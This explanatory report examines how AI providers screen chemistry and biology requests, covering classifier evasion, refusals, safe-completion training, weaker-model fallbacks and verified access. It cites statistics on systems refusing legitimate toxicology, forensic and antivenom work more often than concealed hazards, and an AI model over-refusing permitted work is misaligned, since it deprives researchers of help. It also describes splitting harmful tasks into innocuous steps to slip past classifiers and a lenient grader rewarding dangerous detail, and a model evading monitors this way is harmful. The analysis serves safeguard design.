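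### Harmless steps in a harmful project

The answers to the two questions also depend on how much of a project the screen has access to. A dangerous procedure can include routine steps such as distillation or drying a solvent. A screen that follows the table at the start of this section would allow any question about these steps that doesn't mention a hazardous substance.

*AgentHazard* (2026) measured this problem for AI agents that operate computers. It split harmful tasks into steps and showed them to existing safety classifiers. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the opening steps. With all the steps together, the best flagged only 27%, so seeing every step helped but often wasn't enough to reveal the purpose.

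Linking requests over time can improve screening. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor that kept a record across conversations caught 85% of cyberattack campaigns while refusing something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. Without that record, a monitor had to refuse something in 9.0% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. Even 4.3% is far higher than the refusal rates Anthropic has reported for its recent classifiers. Nobody has published a comparable test for chemistry, where an honest research project also consists of weeks of related steps.

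### Legitimate work that needs the procedure

Requests marked "refuse" can come from people with legitimate purposes, including the phosgene engineer, the defence laboratory that tests gas masks, and forensic chemists, who may need a reference sample of an illegal drug. SafeMolBench treats every request for a procedure to make a hazardous molecule as harmful, and almost half of its hazardous molecules are controlled drugs, some of which licensed companies make as medicines. The 1% refusal rate for allowed questions covers only conceptual questions, so it doesn't measure how the model would respond to these professionals' requests for procedures.

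Destroying or detecting a dangerous substance can require as much practical detail as making it. A screen therefore needs to assess what an operation would achieve, because one that checks only whether a request is operational would treat a decontamination team the same as an attacker.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a biological example. One legitimate task, modelled on antivenom research, is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin and are easy to produce. A harmful counterpart is a request for help producing a toxin itself. Both involve practical protein production, but only the legitimate request openly mentions a toxin.

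Nearly every system refused the 61 legitimate tasks more often than the 46 with a concealed hazard. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the systems to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the providers' filters blocked so many tasks that the models had few left to assess.

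Even a system that understood the engineer's and the forensic chemist's requests perfectly could not decide from them alone whether to help, because the decision depends on whether they are authorised to do the work. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues for separating capability from permission in automated laboratories. The model can propose a procedure, but independent controls, including identity checks and staged approval, determine whether the equipment may carry it out.

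## What can a system do with a flagged question besides refusing it?

When a system can't distinguish a toxicologist's question from a poisoner's, it can answer in general terms, pass the question to a weaker model, or reserve full help for people whose credentials the developer has checked. These responses reduce the harm of a false positive, but most of them also give a malicious user some help.

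| Response | What a wrongly flagged chemist loses | What a malicious user still gains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing from this system |
| Partial answer | Quantities, conditions and other working detail | An overview, and perhaps pointers to other sources |
| Weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models, plus any interruption | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
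| Verified access | Time spent applying, or the stronger help if the application fails | Nothing without approval, but far more help with it |

### Partial answers

OpenAI used a method called safe completion to train GPT-5 to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem that led to it. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The researchers gave o3 two versions of a request for the electrical figures needed to set off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more sinister.

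GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the version o3 had answered. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A licensed fireworks operator would lose only a little time, because the manufacturer's data sheet should contain the figures. An attacker would be referred to the same sources, so the protection depends on how hard they are to obtain and use.

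Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless question, general guidance on a restricted one, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is

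*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *s* runs from 0 for a severe breach of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, and *h* measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

Suppose a chemist asks how to scale up a reaction that has a toxic intermediate, and the possible answers get these invented scores:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
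|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overview of the hazards and the equipment needed | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Training would favour the overview. But if the automated grader gave the full procedure a safety score of 0.7, the procedure's reward would rise to 0.7 and training would favour it instead. Multiplying the scores rules out only the most serious violations, so if the grader is too lenient about moderate ones, the model can learn to provide dangerous detail.

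OpenAI also changed the policy that the grader applies. Models used to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing, but under the new policy they refuse if the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". If a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model still refuses, even when the request is for general information that the policy otherwise allows.

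Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also a more capable model, so the researchers trained a second pair of models that differed only in the safety method. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, a category that probably includes most harmful chemistry.

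Human reviewers compared the same matched pair of models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

The automated helpfulness scores are less persuasive, because a model could gain a point just by replacing refusals with warnings. On the scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal scored 1 and safety advice that didn't address the user's task scored 2. This difference may explain much of the matched model's gain of more than one point on malicious prompts.

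The results most relevant to chemical weapons come from 620 prompts related to biological risk. The matched models were equally safe on these, and safe completion raised the average helpfulness score by about half a point. Among the production models, 14.7% of GPT-5's rule-breaking answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Partial answers make models harder to compare. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, some of the "partial disclosures" that SynthRefusal recorded may have been intentional. A benchmark that credits only full refusals scores a safe overview as a failure.

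*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious variant that refuses the same questions but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A chemist who was wrongly refused would still not get the answer but might learn what caused the refusal.

### How a fallback works

When a classifier flags a chemistry request on Fable 5 or 5.1, Anthropic re-runs it on Opus 5 in the same conversation, notifies the user, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for the newer Opus 5.5, which passes dual-use requests in toxicology, virology and molecular design to Opus 5. Opus 5 doesn't pass biology or chemistry questions to another model, but it has its own safeguards and may still refuse.

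One flag can affect later answers too, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. After that, the stronger model may fall back again if the flagged message is still in the conversation, since the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A laboratory manager who uploads a poisons manual and asks for a shorter table of contents could trigger a fallback without typing anything about poisons. Anthropic presumably checks attachments because a file can contain a dangerous request as easily as a message can.

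Users who don't want automatic switching can turn it off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

On the API, automatic switching is off unless the developer sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means the request succeeded, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code could record a blocked question as complete. In an automated chemistry project with thousands of questions, the missing answers might go unnoticed for some time.

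### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before answering, to deter attackers. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked message of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so an attacker could make 100,000 attempts for about $1,000. A chemist who attaches 100,000 tokens of laboratory reports pays about $1 each time a request is wrongly blocked, unless a discount for previously processed text applies. The charge therefore does fairly little to deter a well-funded attacker, and it costs honest users more when they attach more material.

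If a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text produced so far, whichever classifier triggered the block. The user pays separately for the weaker model's answer, at that model's rate. Anthropic gives a credit towards the cost of having the weaker model process the conversation from scratch.

### When is a weaker model good enough?

The cost of a fallback depends on how much worse the second model is at the user's task. Anthropic has published results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on two tests that illustrate the range:

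| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions, without tools) | 60.9% | 56.6% | 4.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks for an AI agent) | 52.6% | 29.0% | 23.6 points |

If a filter wrongly redirected 50 questions like those on the exam, the user would get about two more wrong answers. If it wrongly redirected 50 research tasks, about 12 more would fail. Neither test is specific to chemistry. The real gap between the two models may be wider, because Fable 5.1's scores include any biology tasks that its safeguards passed to Opus 5.

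How much a scientist loses when the system switches models can also change even if the filter stays the same. The original Fable 5 scored 24.7% on the research tasks, slightly below Opus 5, so by this measure a scientist lost nothing when the system switched to Opus. After Fable 5.1 replaced the original, the same switch cut the success rate by nearly half.

However, the same gap limits a malicious user, so a fallback works best when honest users ask easy questions and dangerous projects are hard. That describes coursework fairly well, but a toxicologist with a long research project may need the same abilities as someone developing a poison.

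The protection from switching to a weaker model also depends on how often that model refuses. In SynthRefusal, Opus 5 refused controlled targets far less often than Fable 5 did, so it could answer many requests that Fable 5 blocks. Its average refusal rate doesn't show how it handles a nerve agent, because the targets included sports-banned medicines as well as warfare agents. It does suggest that for many controlled substances, the protection comes mainly from Opus 5 being less capable.

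A developer also needs a fallback model that is less capable in the restricted subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Sending a flagged protein-design request from Fable 5.1 to an unguarded Opus 5.5 would therefore have added very little protection. This fits Anthropic's decision to give Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable's and to send its flagged requests to the older Opus 5. If newer models keep improving while the fallback stays the same, researchers will lose more capability with each false positive.

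### Verified access

Anthropic offers the Life Sciences Verification Program to researchers who need the restricted abilities. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that it had developed the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Participants can use Mythos 5.1 with adjusted biology safeguards, while its other safeguards stay in place. The program also applies more permissive rules to biology-related work on Opus and Sonnet models.

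Approval makes little difference to scientists whose work rarely triggers a filter. Anthropic reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The benefit should be much larger for a toxicologist, whose ordinary work is in the restricted area.

OpenAI applies the same principle with GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for selected users. The model refused few of SynthRefusal's controlled targets, so most of the protection has to come from how OpenAI selects those users.

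Anthropic's criteria favour established institutions. In 2025 it was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually vetting their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with company policies and their information security. The current programme is for organisations doing legitimate life-sciences research, which may use the models for internal research and development. Anthropic's September announcement mentioned vetted individuals as well as organisations, but the company initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

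These conditions leave out many people with legitimate questions. An independent toxicologist has no organisation for Anthropic to examine, and a student can get access only if their university or laboratory has joined. A small company doing lawful work may struggle to show the security practices of a large pharmaceutical firm. In September, a university laboratory in Brazil couldn't get Mythos 5.1, however good its credentials.

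Questions from chemists outside the life sciences can trigger the same filter, but the help page offers blocked users only the life-sciences and cybersecurity programmes. A medicinal chemist would probably fit the life-sciences programme, but an engineer at a phosgene plant, a forensic chemist or someone who destroys old munitions might not.

Other schemes fill only some of these gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic invited applications for rare-disease research grants and said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Anthropic also offers scientists a subscription plan that makes Claude cheaper, but this doesn't help those whose work triggers a classifier. Only a principal investigator or equivalent can register for the plan, so a student can't sign up alone.

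### Does vetting reduce the risk enough?

A verified identity is better evidence than a purpose typed into a chat, because it is harder to fake. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask restricted chemistry questions is malicious. If they all apply for access, and vetting admits half of the honest applicants but only 1 in 200 of the malicious ones, about one approved user in a million is malicious. The average risk per user is then 100 times lower than before vetting, assuming a malicious user could do the same amount of harm in both cases.

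Malicious users who get approved could probably do more harm than they could with the ordinary service, because approval unlocks a stronger model with fewer restrictions. If the unlocked model added 100 times as much expected harm in the wrong hands as the ordinary service, the whole gain from vetting would disappear. The comparison also has to include stolen accounts and approved employees who later turn malicious. Checks on an organisation's information security protect better against stolen accounts than against malicious employees.

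### Trust signals and privacy

Verification can be a matter of degree. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", though its help page doesn't list them. In principle, evidence such as a confirmed employer or a long history of ordinary use could lower the estimated probability that a flagged request is harmful. The system could then answer a question from a chemist with a trusted account that it would block from a new account.

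Considering a user's account history when a question is flagged could reduce false positives without weakening protection against unknown users, but only if that history is hard to fake. An attacker might buy an old account or spend months asking harmless questions. A new student would look suspicious because their account had no history.

The privacy objection to verifying users is that a chemist may have to reveal their identity, employer and past questions to get a lawful answer. A company may also have good reason to keep its unpublished compounds secret. The forum post *Claude may require identity verification in some cases* reproduces a list of what a user may need for verification, including a physical government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. If records linking those documents to questions about poisons leaked, they could embarrass or endanger an innocent user.

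Stronger access can also require more monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers in the cybersecurity programme can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains nothing, but Anthropic doesn't mention life sciences customers in this exception.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to address the privacy objection. Automated checks still run, but the prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and that the system gives them the same privacy as a policy of retaining no data.

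That is a reasonable answer for a pharmaceutical company worried about trade secrets. It helps a student or an independent researcher much less, because they have no corporate cloud storage or compliance staff. Leaving human review to the customer also works better against a rogue employee than against a malicious organisation, so the initial vetting matters more.

### Feedback and appeals

A user who thinks a block was wrong can report it through the "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow and improve its safeguards, so a chemist's complaint may help the next person who asks a similar question. The company doesn't promise on its help pages to review the individual request or restore the answer. To help the original user, an appeal would need a reviewer who knows enough chemistry to judge the question and can decide in time, which for a doctor treating a poisoned patient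 would mean in less than an hour.

Feedback also mostly reveals wrongful blocks, because a malicious user who gets a dangerous answer has good reason not to report it. A developer that adjusted its filter only in response to complaints would keep loosening it without learning how many dangerous requests it had begun to let through.
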